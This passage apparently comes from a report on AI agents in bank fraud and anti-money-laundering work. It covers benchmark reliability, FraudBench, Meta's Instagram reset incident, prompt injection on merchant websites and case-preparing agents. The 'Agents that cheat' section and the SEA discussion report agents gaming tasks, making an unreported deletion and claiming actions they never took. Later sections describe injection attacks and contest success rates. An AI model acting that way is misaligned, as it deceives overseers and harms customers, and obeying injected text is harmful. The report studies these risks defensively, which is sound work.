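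Small models appeal to operators because they are faster and cheaper, and the difference in price matters at millions of requests a day. In their earlier paper, *RISK*, Chen and colleagues report that a typical ten-step task took more than 200 seconds with a leading commercial model and under 60 with RISK-R1, a small model they had trained themselves.

RISK-R1's score of 70.5 percent on live websites is not comparable with the much lower scores in *RiskWebWorld*, because the tasks were different. The paper also does not give the number of live tasks. The only models that took both tests scored almost nothing on either, so their results don't help compare the two.

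The two papers also seem to define success differently. One untrained model in the *RISK* test finished only 8.3 percent of its tasks within the step limit, but its listed success rate is 46.4 percent. This is possible only if Chen and colleagues calculated success rates from finished tasks alone. RISK-R1 finished 87.6 percent of its tasks, so its success rate over all tasks would be about 62 percent. By the same calculation, a general model about ten times the size of RISK-R1, with no special training, would reach 61 percent, so most of RISK-R1's lead would disappear.

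### How small errors add up

A GUI agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail often, because tasks have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task therefore succeeds 67 percent of the time at 98 percent per step (0.98²⁰), and 82 percent of the time at 99 percent per step. To finish 95 percent of 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.7 percent of its steps right.

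Repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. An agent that errs on 2 percent of steps but notices and fixes half of its errors effectively succeeds on 99 percent of steps, so it finishes 82 percent of 20-step tasks instead of 67 percent.

Real errors are not independent, and the *RISK* paper has some evidence of that. On recorded web pages, RISK-R1 chose the right action in 88.3 percent of single steps. If its errors were independent, it would complete a seven-step task, about the average length in the training data, 42 percent of the time. Instead, it got every action right in 82.8 percent of multi-step tasks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but errors concentrated in a few hard tasks would produce this pattern. That concentration helps an operator that can identify the hard tasks and send them to people, but it is a problem if the hard tasks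 are all of one kind, such as merchants registered in a country whose company register the agent handles poorly.

The harm an error can do depends on what the agent has permission to change. In *RiskWebWorld* a wrong click usually wastes a step. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, that in a live system the same error can delete a file or send money. They also describe a hazard specific to screens, which is that the page can change after the agent looks at it and before it clicks. If a list of customer accounts refreshes in that interval, the agent could click on the wrong customer.

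### The same task, run again

Newer models have overtaken every model tested in *RiskWebWorld*, so 49 percent is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. Later tests of computer use cover office work rather than fraud, but they help show which weaknesses better models no longer have.

One of those weaknesses is inconsistency. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents several times on each task in OSWorld, a widely used set of short desktop jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2 percent of runs and solved 61.2 percent of tasks in all three attempts. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten tries but about 36 percent all ten times, so its result varied between runs on about four tasks in ten.

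An operator could use this variation as a warning sign by running each check twice and sending disagreements to an analyst. This would miss errors the agent makes every time, which seem to be common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61 percent of the tasks three times in a row. If it had an equal chance on every task, that figure would have been only 35 percent. It was higher because the agent reliably solved some tasks and reliably failed others, so two matching answers from the same agent are weaker evidence than they look.

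Inconsistency is also unfair to merchants. Two shops with nearly identical records could get different findings on the same afternoon, and neither could learn why. Even the screen's appearance can affect the result. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the three runs, the share of tasks that Claude solved in all three fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

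After the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what would count as success, the GPT-5 agent solved 57.6 percent of tasks in all three attempts, up from 45.4 percent, and Claude solved 67.3 percent. They took the wording from the scoring program, so a procedure written in advance by a fraud team might help less. Removing randomness from the models' choices made two small models more consistent and a third less consistent.

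### Long cases

A full merchant investigation takes longer than looking up a ship. The closest test is *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 workflows from XLANG Lab and its collaborators that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One workflow, filing an expense claim, is close to what a fraud analyst does apart from the subject. The agent has to read the policy, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to bank records, and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email may change the task halfway through.

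Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 83.5 percent on the short tasks of a revised OSWorld, completed 20.6 percent of these. It averaged 54.8 percent with partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 percent. The researchers broke down some models' results by workflow length, and none of those models completed a workflow that would take a person more than 163 minutes. The researchers ran their own copies of the email, banking and other web services that the tasks rely on, partly because live sites block bots.

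The agents handled individual screens well, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on noticing and repairing their own errors, although repair stops small errors from adding up. In a version of the test that allowed one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 took about 190 steps per task and completed 18.5 percent of tasks. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 99.1 percent success per step, so an agent that rarely fails at a single step can still fail most long cases.

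Long cases are also expensive. The best Claude Opus 4.8 run cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task, because it completed only about a fifth of them. An operator would still have to find out which ones. GPT-5.5 cost just under $200 per completed task. The researchers ran these tests in June 2026, and models released since then may do considerably better. Until an operator has tested a newer model on its own long cases, it has good reason to split an investigation into short lookups with a check after each, the form that *RiskWebWorld* tests.

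### Agents that cheat

The failures so far involve no shortcuts, but an agent can also finish a task in a way it was not supposed to. In fraud work, that might mean writing "registration confirmed" without opening the company register, or copying the registration number from the merchant's own website. *RiskWebWorld* could not detect either, because Chen and colleagues score only the final answer. Since an honest merchant's website gives the correct number, copying it would produce a wrong answer only for the dishonest merchants the check is meant to catch.

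The rate of cheating varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one incident in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

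None of the published examples involves fraud checks, so the cheating rates may not apply here. If they did, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 80 cases in a queue of 10,000 and Gemini 4 Neon on about 800. An operator that picks its model by success rate alone could miss that difference, because successful cheating raises the success rate.

Capable models may still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute tested earlier models on cybersecurity tasks with strict limits, and every one of them tried to cheat. Across 475 runs per model, the rates included 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute attributes much of the behaviour to how developers train a model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety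 institute tried to cheat*. With that in mind, it is at least worth examining a training scheme that rewards correct answers and never penalises wrong ones, like the one Chen and colleagues used.

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and said their actions were wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. The software around the agent is a more reliable source, because it can log every page the browser opens. Ant International's monitoring system already records the details of each run. If the agent reports a match in the company register but the log shows no visit to the register, the operator can reject the finding.

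Rejecting a cheat may not be enough if other agents can read the file. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. When later given an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had only ever seen an empty record.

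Vaid's tasks had automatic checks that agents could game, and a fraud team's case files may not give agents the same incentive. But case files are shared, and an agent would naturally read an earlier agent's notes on the same merchant. A bank needs to keep rejected work so that it can explain its decisions later, but it can store that work where analysts and auditors can read it and other agents can't.

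## FraudBench: a banking agent facing a dishonest caller

FraudBench, a benchmark from August 2026, tests a customer-service agent at an invented bank where some callers lie. Unlike the agents in *RiskWebWorld*, this agent has to talk to the person it is checking. It has 17 privileged tools and a library of 698 internal policy documents. At a real bank, such an agent may be able to change contact details, reset a PIN or move money, so a routine request can turn into a fraud decision.

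FraudBench's agent calls tools instead of operating a screen, so the results don't show how well a GUI agent would use a bank's software.

A language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller. Both sides can change the accounts, and the agent can give the caller access to some extra tools. In one example, the caller poses as a customer, gets the agent to read out the contact details on file, and then asks for a transfer to somebody else's account. Each scenario has its own requirements, and the agent must meet all of them, so leaking a single detail counts as a failure. FraudBench has 150 scenarios. The published runs used 107 of them: nine for each of ten kinds of fraud, and 17 chains, in which the caller uses one part of the conversation to prepare for a later request. The designers held back the other 43, all of them chains.

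### Identity, permission and history

A caller can prove their identity and still lack permission for what they ask. Suppose the bicycle shop's bookkeeper calls the bank and answers every security question correctly, but the owner has only given her permission to read statements. If she asks the agent to send the shop's card takings to a new account, the agent should refuse. Some FraudBench scenarios meet every condition for a request except one, to identify agents that check most of the policy but not all of it.

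A request can also be valid on its own but unsafe because of what came before it. For example, a customer might mention early in a conversation that a man from "the bank's security team" is on her other phone, then pass the identity check ten minutes later and ask to move her savings to a new account. She has met the formal conditions for a transfer, but her earlier remark suggests that somebody is defrauding her. An earlier failed login, an account lock or a password the caller accidentally revealed can matter in the same way. The designers plan to hide the earlier messages from the agent in some runs to test whether its decisions depend on them.

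An agent that refused every caller would defeat most of FraudBench's fraudsters, but it would also be unsafe for honest customers. A traveller whose wallet has just been stolen, for example, needs the bank to block her card and send a new one. The designers plan to pair the attacks with matching requests from honest customers and report the two success rates separately. The published runs include no honest customers, so they don't yet measure whether an agent still helps them.

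### Which frauds got through

Four models completed all 107 scenarios, with a search tool meant to retrieve the right policy documents. The table shows how many attacks each model resisted.

| Kind of attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money mules (9) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Scams in which the customer authorises the payment (9) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
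| Customers cheating their own bank (9) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Seven other kinds (63) | 47 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Chains (17) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All (107) | 69 (64.5%) | 62 (57.9%) | 57 (53.3%) | 53 (49.5%) |

A money mule lets stolen money pass through their own account. The mule is usually the real account holder and can pass any identity check, so the agent has to notice that the explanation for the money makes no sense. The customer is also genuine in the next two rows, but either a scammer is directing the payment or the customer is lying to the bank. Together, the models resisted 32 percent of attacks in these three rows and 72 percent in the seven other kinds, which include stolen accounts and card fraud.

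One explanation is that the models treat a successful identity check as enough to rule out fraud. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so the scores can't confirm this. If so, it is a bad sign for merchant checks, where the suspect may well be the registered owner of a real company.

Nearly all of the difference between the four models came from genuine customers and chains. They performed almost the same on the seven other kinds of case, so an operator that tested only for impostors would see little reason to prefer one model to another.

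Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 percent when it had to find the relevant policy among the 698 documents itself, as it would in a real bank. (Three of those runs failed for technical reasons and are excluded.) Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested only under this harder condition, scored 55.1 percent. The designers attribute the fall to poor searching, but they have matched particular documents to only 21 scenarios so far, and it is unclear what the easier condition changed in the rest.

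### How firm the scores are

Each model had one try at each scenario. With 107 scenarios, chance alone can move a score by about nine points in either direction, so Gemini 3.6 Flash may not be better than Nemotron. A single try is also little evidence of how a model would handle a fraudster who calls again. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a security test of 35 office and customer-support tasks, repeated each task five times. A subset of the models it tested behaved safely in 72 percent of single runs, but the chance of behaving safely in all five was 60 percent. FraudBench's designers plan four tries per scenario.

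The grading is a bigger weakness. GPT-5.4 Nano, which also plays the fraudster, reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met the requirements. It can pass an agent that said the right things but made a forbidden transfer. The designers plan to add a program that inspects the agent's commands and the state of the accounts, but the published scores don't include that check.

Aleksandrov and colleagues already use such checks. In their identity-spoofing tasks, a program searches the log for refunds to unverified customers, whatever the agent told the caller. Agents failed 4.0 percent of these runs when they worked without a live customer and 16.9 percent when a simulated customer could talk to them. There are only three such tasks, and in one of them an honest customer passes verification and asks for a refund. The 16.9 percent combines all three, so it doesn't separate agents that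 gave in to fraudsters from agents that mishandled the honest customer.

FraudBench's scores also can't be used directly in the cost calculation for the invented payment queue. They imply that 35 to 51 percent of attacks succeed, compared with a 10 percent miss rate for the invented agent, but the benchmark has no honest callers and so gives no false-positive rate. An operator therefore can't tell whether Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted more attacks because it judged better or because it refused more people.

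None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026. FraudBench mentions Claude Fable 5 only to explain that it did not play the caller because models with heavy safety training often refuse to act as fraudsters, which would make the bank's agent look safer than it is.

A newer test suggests that stronger models do better against impostors, though its agents work for the customer. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave personal agents access to a user's payment and messaging apps, then had an impostor message the agents. The impostor obtained money or login details from GPT-6 in 16.9 percent of the Chinese-language tasks, the only ones GPT-6 was tested on. The rate was 35.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

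GPT-6 rarely resisted fraud by checking the caller's claims. It verified only 13.8 percent of the claims it had a chance to verify, and no model reached 32 percent. An agent that resists fraud mainly by declining requests may also decline honest ones, but the results would not show this because every task in the test is an attack.

Some agents also reported checks and other actions they hadn't carried out. Over 160 Chinese tasks, He and colleagues counted 195 times when Claude Opus 4.6 reported doing something, such as calling the police, without using any tool to do it. GPT-6 did so 54 times. When the researchers added safety instructions for another model, GLM-5, successful attacks fell from 61.8 to 36.9 percent and verification doubled, but false reports rose from 187 to 221. In a bank's file, a false report could be a note that the agent had called the customer back on the number on record.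 An analyst might release a payment because of that note, so the operator needs to check it against the call log, as with register lookups.

### Account recovery at Instagram

In 2026, attackers used an AI support tool to take over real accounts. Meta had announced in March that its support assistant for Facebook and Instagram would be able to reset passwords, as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, confirms that the failure involved both account recovery and an identity check:

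1. Somebody who claimed to be locked out of an Instagram account asked for a password-reset link and gave an email address.
2. The system should have rejected any address that did not belong to the account. It sent the link anyway.
3. The person set a new password and logged in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a further proof such as a code from the owner's phone.

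The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, more than six weeks later. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that the true number may be smaller, because some of those resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. The attackers took over accounts including the Obama White House's dormant account and the cosmetics chain Sephora's. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

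Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the attacks, and it also cancelled the outstanding links. More users reported losing their accounts the day after a spokesperson said the problem was fixed, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Those reports don't establish whether the same flaw was responsible.

Press headlines describe a chatbot that handed over accounts when asked. Meta maintains that the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code that failed to compare the addresses. Meta has an interest in that explanation, but if it is correct, a more sceptical model might have made little difference, and a test like FraudBench would have missed the flaw because the test runs on an invented bank's software rather than the operator's own.

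In a safer design, neither the agent nor the caller could choose the address that receives the reset link. The reset command would accept only an account name and send the link to the address already on file, so a caller could not redirect it by deceiving the agent. Owners who have lost access to that address would need another route, with a stricter check. An operator can test its commands by assuming that a fraudster has completely fooled the agent and seeing what the software still refuses to do.

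### Evidence written by the suspect

A dishonest merchant may never need to talk to the agent, because the agent will read the merchant's website, invoices and adverts, and any of these can carry a prompt injection. FraudBench covers such attacks as only one of its ten kinds of fraud, and the four models together resisted 27 of the 36.

Prompt injections are rare on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They found more through two other search services, and about 87 percent of the combined collection was invisible to a person looking at the page. An analyst who opened the same site as the agent would therefore probably not notice the injection.

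This is probably an undercount, especially for fraud. The researchers searched for known English phrases and could not detect a site that shows one page to a bank's agent and another to everyone else. Google ran a similar scan several times and found mostly pranks and experiments, but the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has reported its first real case of a page built to get past an AI system that reviews adverts.

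Finding an injection does not prove that a merchant is dishonest. Many of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to stop AI companies from copying personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors. A photographer who sells prints, for example, could use one to protect her work. Only about a tenth were meant to improve how an AI system presented a product, person or source. Visitors had also left a small number in places such as comment sections, so a competitor could plant one on an honest shop's page. An agent that flagged every site with an injection as fraudulent would add false positives, and rivals could cause them on purpose.

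Most web injections failed in a test by Khodayari and colleagues, who gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 percent of runs when the page was plain text, and in 1.1 percent when it was an outline that preserved the page's structure, which is closer to what a GUI agent sees. Small models followed it in 8 percent of plain-text runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measures only whether the text could divert them.

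Skilled attackers succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the competition that Gabani cites, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. The success rate was 3.13 percent against agents that operated a screen, some of them in mock content-moderation dashboards, and 4.82 percent against tool-calling agents. Rates varied widely between models. On screen tasks, 16.2 percent of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 percent against Claude Opus 4.5.

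In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. An analyst who read only that answer would have had no warning of those attacks.

Unlike most fraudsters, contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.13 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a fraudster learns from failures and may reuse whatever worked.

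Newer models are much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, though that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2 percent. On a more general test from Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The browser result also comes from Anthropic's own software, and operators that run the same model in a different system may not get the same protection. The operators most at risk are probably those that use small models to save money on a large queue.

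A read-only login limits the damage from an injected instruction but doesn't remove it. The instruction can't make the agent release a payment, but it can make the agent write "business verified" in the file, and the analyst or software that acts on the file can release the payment. Dziemian and colleagues recommend systems that keep untrusted text away from whatever decides the next action. In a merchant check, one agent could read the website and return only a few fixed fields, such as the company's name and registration number. A separate program that never sees the website could then compare those fields with the company register.

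That separation doesn't protect against an ordinary lie. A merchant can falsely claim on its website that it has traded since 1998, and the agent can copy the date accurately. The file should record who supplied each fact, and a date from the merchant's own site should count as confirmed only once it matches a source the merchant doesn't control.

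## Agents that prepare cases for human investigators: the FIS and Anthropic system

In May 2026, the bank-software company FIS and the AI company Anthropic announced the Financial Crimes AI Agent, which puts together case files for bank investigators. It works on alerts about money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money, but much of the investigation is the same as for fraud. According to FIS (2026), the agent collects evidence from a bank's core systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns, and sends the highest-risk cases to an investigator. FIS also promises better narratives for suspicious activity reports, in which US banks tell the authorities what they have found.

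FIS is the vendor, Anthropic is the model developer, and each bank that uses the agent is the operator. Anthropic's engineers work inside FIS on the agent's design and ways to test it. BMO in Canada and Amalgamated Bank in the US were to deploy it first.

The announcement contains few numbers. FIS promises to cut investigation times from "hours to minutes" in one sentence and from "days to minutes" in another. It also promises fewer false positives, which means little without a figure for missed laundering, because an agent that cleared every alert would have no false positives.

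In October, FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reported that FIS was offering all US banks an anti-money laundering (AML) agent built with Anthropic, called the "AML Investigations Agent". This is probably the same product under a new name. As of early December 2026, no error rate appears to be public, and it is unclear whether BMO or Amalgamated uses the agent on live alerts.

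Another bank, FNBO in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Faster research is useful only if the findings are still right, and evidence on that has to come from similar systems.

### What similar systems have achieved

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that drafts suspicious activity reports:

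1. Software organises the alert data and masks personal details before an outside model sees them.
2. Conventional classifiers estimate which crimes the case resembles, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer.
3. A planning agent calls on specialist agents. One looks for sudden bursts of payments, for example, and another searches news reports and sanctions lists.
4. A writing agent drafts the narrative, and a checking agent compares its names, dates and amounts with the data.
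5. An investigator corrects the draft.

They divided the work this way because a single language model did badly when they simply gave it the case data. It handled simple cases, but in complicated ones it invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the model had saved. Those tests used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and current models may invent less.

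Naik and colleagues report that the finished system's drafts are 70 percent complete and save investigators about 61 percent of their time. They did not measure completeness or time saved directly. Six investigators rated the drafts from 1 to 5, and the percentages are the average ratings, 3.52 and 3.06, divided by five. By that method, even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20 percent time saving. The 3.06 rating for time saved is close to the middle of the scale. The paper does not give the number of drafts rated.

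The card-fraud system of Shuster and colleagues, first called FAA and later FIA, has more reliable performance figures. Its near-perfect scores come from 500 investigations in each of two synthetic datasets. Half of the payments were fraudulent, which inflates the share of flags that are correct. In one dataset, the system wrongly flagged about 6 of 250 legitimate payments, and 98 percent of its flags were correct. If only 5 percent of payments were fraudulent, as in the invented payment queue, 68 percent of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

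A second experiment is closer to how a bank would use such a system. Shuster and colleagues had a conventional model score about half a million payments and gave their agent only the 1,500 with the least certain scores. The share of fraud caught rose from 68 to 74 percent in one dataset and from 69 to 79 percent in the other, with very few false alarms. These results are a good reason to send agents the borderline cases, at least if real fraud resembles the synthetic fraud in the experiment. Sending only those cases also limits cost, because a single investigation used more than 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

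The best evidence from a working bank comes from OCBC in Singapore, whose system looks for money mules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed pipeline rather than an agent. A conventional classifier scores each customer on 280 features, such as how money coming in compares with money going out. A second program works out how much each feature contributed to the score. A language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a short narrative, which an analyst reads before deciding.

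Three analysts used the system for a month and confirmed 89 percent of its alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

The classifier probably accounts for much of an improvement that large. But the people who confirmed the alerts had read the narratives first, and a persuasive narrative could raise the confirmation rate by itself. OCBC introduced the classifier and the narratives together, so we cannot separate their effects using these results. Providing narratives for a random half of one month's alerts would have been enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points.

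### Calibration, and why a threshold needs it

OCBC has published more about its system than is usual in this field. Gabani surveyed 49 sources, of which 18 covered fraud and investigation, 14 covered moderation and 17 covered general problems such as prompt injection. Gabani found no clear figures for delay, cost or calibration in any of the fraud sources. Four of the moderation sources had some evidence on speed, cost or efficiency, but Gabani made an extra search for moderation systems in live use, which may explain part of the difference.

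The evidence on investigation agents is even more limited, because most of it concerns three systems: Co-Investigator AI, FAA, and CASE, which gathers intelligence on scams. The survey counts the FAA evaluation as human or user evidence, but in the current version of the FAA paper, two language models graded the findings because Shuster and colleagues had no fraud expert on their team.

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates of fraud. About 30 percent of the cases it scores at 30 percent should turn out to be fraudulent. A system can rank cases perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score in a calibrated system would keep the ranking the same, but about 30 percent of the cases now scored at 15 percent would be fraudulent.

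That matters once a score triggers an action. At the invented queue's costs of $800 for a missed fraud and $150 for a wrongful freeze, the threshold for freezing an account is 16 percent. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 customers at 30 percent, but only 100 of them are fraudsters. The operator freezes them all, and the 900 wrongful freezes cost $135,000. Leaving them all alone would have cost $80,000. The inflated score added $55,000 in costs, although the operator applied its rule correctly.

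The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts cases into groups by score and averages the gap between the predicted and actual share of fraud, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − f_b|

n_b is the number of cases in group b, N is the total number of cases, s_b is the group's average score, and f_b is the share of the group that proved fraudulent.

Zhang and colleagues corrected their classifier's scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past cases with known outcomes. After the correction, the scores were off by an average of 0.079 overall and 0.021, or about two percentage points, among cases that scored 0.8 or more, the level at which OCBC raises an alert.

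The result does not carry over to other thresholds. Below 0.8, the groups had eight cases or fewer, too few to show whether the scores were right. A bank that wanted to act at 16 percent would have to test its scores again around that level.

The average error can also be small because errors for different groups cancel out. At OCBC, the customer's age was the most influential feature, and older customers tended to get higher scores. If the scores were too high for older customers and too low for younger ones, the average might not show it, so a bank should check calibration separately for each group it has reason to worry about.

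All of this concerns OCBC's classifier. Language models can also produce confidence scores. The agents in Co-Investigator AI attach them to their reasoning, but Naik and colleagues do not report how accurate the scores are.

### What a prepared case can leave out

Suppose an agent investigates the bicycle shop's weekend jump in sales. Its narrative describes the jump, three disputed payments and a recent change of bank account, with a link to the record for each. The agent also finds a notice that a large cycling race passed the shop that weekend, but leaves it out as irrelevant. An analyst who checked every sentence of the narrative would find no mistake, and would have to repeat the agent's search to learn about the race.

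In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent finds evidence and then leaves it out of its submission. They used 24 real cryptocurrency cases with about 5 million transfers on Ethereum, a public ledger. The agent started from a few known transfers, looked up accounts and payments for up to 50 rounds, and then submitted a list of the transfers it identified as part of the case. The software logged everything the agent saw, so the researchers could compare this log with the submitted list.

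In an average case, the agent running GPT-6 Astra saw 85 percent of the relevant transfers but submitted only 69 percent of those it had seen. On average, it recovered 60 percent of the relevant transfers, and 81 percent of the transfers it submitted were correct. Results varied widely between cases, as four of them show.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Share the agent saw | Transfers submitted | Correct |
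|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 712 | 712 |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 100% | 648 | 49 |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2% | 2,085 | 1,964 |

Every transfer on the Vulcan Forged list is correct, so the list would probably pass any review, but a third of the relevant transfers are missing. The agent deliberately left out some of them because it could not confirm their connection to the theft after the stolen money had mixed with other funds. That may be good judgment, but an investigator should know about it. In the Lendf.Me case, nearly all the transfers that the agent saw and left out had moved no money, so leaving them out did little harm.

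At Bitpoint, the agent made the opposite mistake and tied 599 other transfers to the case. In a bank, some of those could be payments by customers unconnected to the case. A transfer counts as correct here if it matches the labels from earlier research, which may have gaps. Fu and colleagues also ran each case only once.

A reviewer who checks only the submitted transfers learns almost nothing about how complete the list is. In repeated runs on Bybit, about 92 percent of Astra's submitted transfers were correct, compared with 93 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had seen about 2 percent of the relevant transfers, but Astra kept 52 percent of the relevant ones it saw, while Sol kept less than 5 percent.

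Evidence can also be lost after the agent finishes investigating. The system that Shuster and colleagues built filters its findings before it writes the analyst's report. The two models graded the evidence before it was filtered, so their good marks don't show whether the filter removes anything important.

OCBC's narratives omit some information by design. The language model is allowed to mention only the ten features that contributed most to a customer's score, although across all customers even the top fifteen account for only 46 percent of the total contribution. The required format has places for red flags, reasons and references to evidence, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention one for an innocent explanation.

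The bank also had to choose between accuracy and completeness. Evaluators gave its chosen model 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness, while a rival model scored 3.65 and 3.30. The choice is defensible, and the chosen model was also more than three times as fast, at 5.7 seconds per alert. But all 20 alerts in the comparison concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not measure what the narratives leave out when the customer is innocent, which is when an omission can do the customer the most harm.

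### Whether the investigator decides

FIS and OCBC both leave the decision to a person. The division of work may not last, since Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference that the future is agents working autonomously alongside employees, as Ni (2026), in *Stop prompting, start delegating*, reports. Even now, a person who signs every decision may be making few of them. (What the law counts as human involvement is a separate matter.)

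Investigators decide only the cases that reach the top of the list. OCBC's classifier scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100. The rest go uninvestigated because of their low scores, unless another control flags them. An agent that ranks laundering alerts could have the same effect if a bank let its staff work down the list until they ran out of time.

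In the cases that people do open, automation bias can be strong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. These students missed 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3 percent. Both groups had the same information on their instruments. An investigator with a prepared file is in a similar position when the agent leaves something out, although in a bank the missing fact may be much harder to find than a reading on a dial.

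Professionals are also vulnerable to wrong answers from a machine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard risk categories, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
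|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Some of these errors were off by only one category, so not all of them would have changed the patient's treatment.

Fraud analysts may do better or worse than radiologists. If they did about the same, the inexperienced ones would resemble the weaker reviewers in the invented queue, who free only 20 percent of the innocent customers. No published experiment seems to have measured this with fraud analysts and agent-written case files. As Gabani points out, claims that language models help reviewers are based on tests of the system's output, but they need controlled tests of the reviewers' decisions.

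A well-written narrative could make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which more than 90 percent of non-experts found narratives of this kind convincing, and they treat this as an advantage of the method. It is an advantage when the alert is right, but a reviewer handling a wrong alert would be better off with a less convincing narrative.

### Links to the source records

The simplest remedy is to make the agent link each statement to a record, so that the investigator can check it. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested this on synthetic money-laundering alerts. When a language model worked without retrieving records, 62 percent of its citations pointed to real evidence. That figure rose to 96 percent when the model had to retrieve and cite records, and to 98 percent with further checks. The share of sentences whose cited record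 contained the stated facts rose from 54 to 88 percent.

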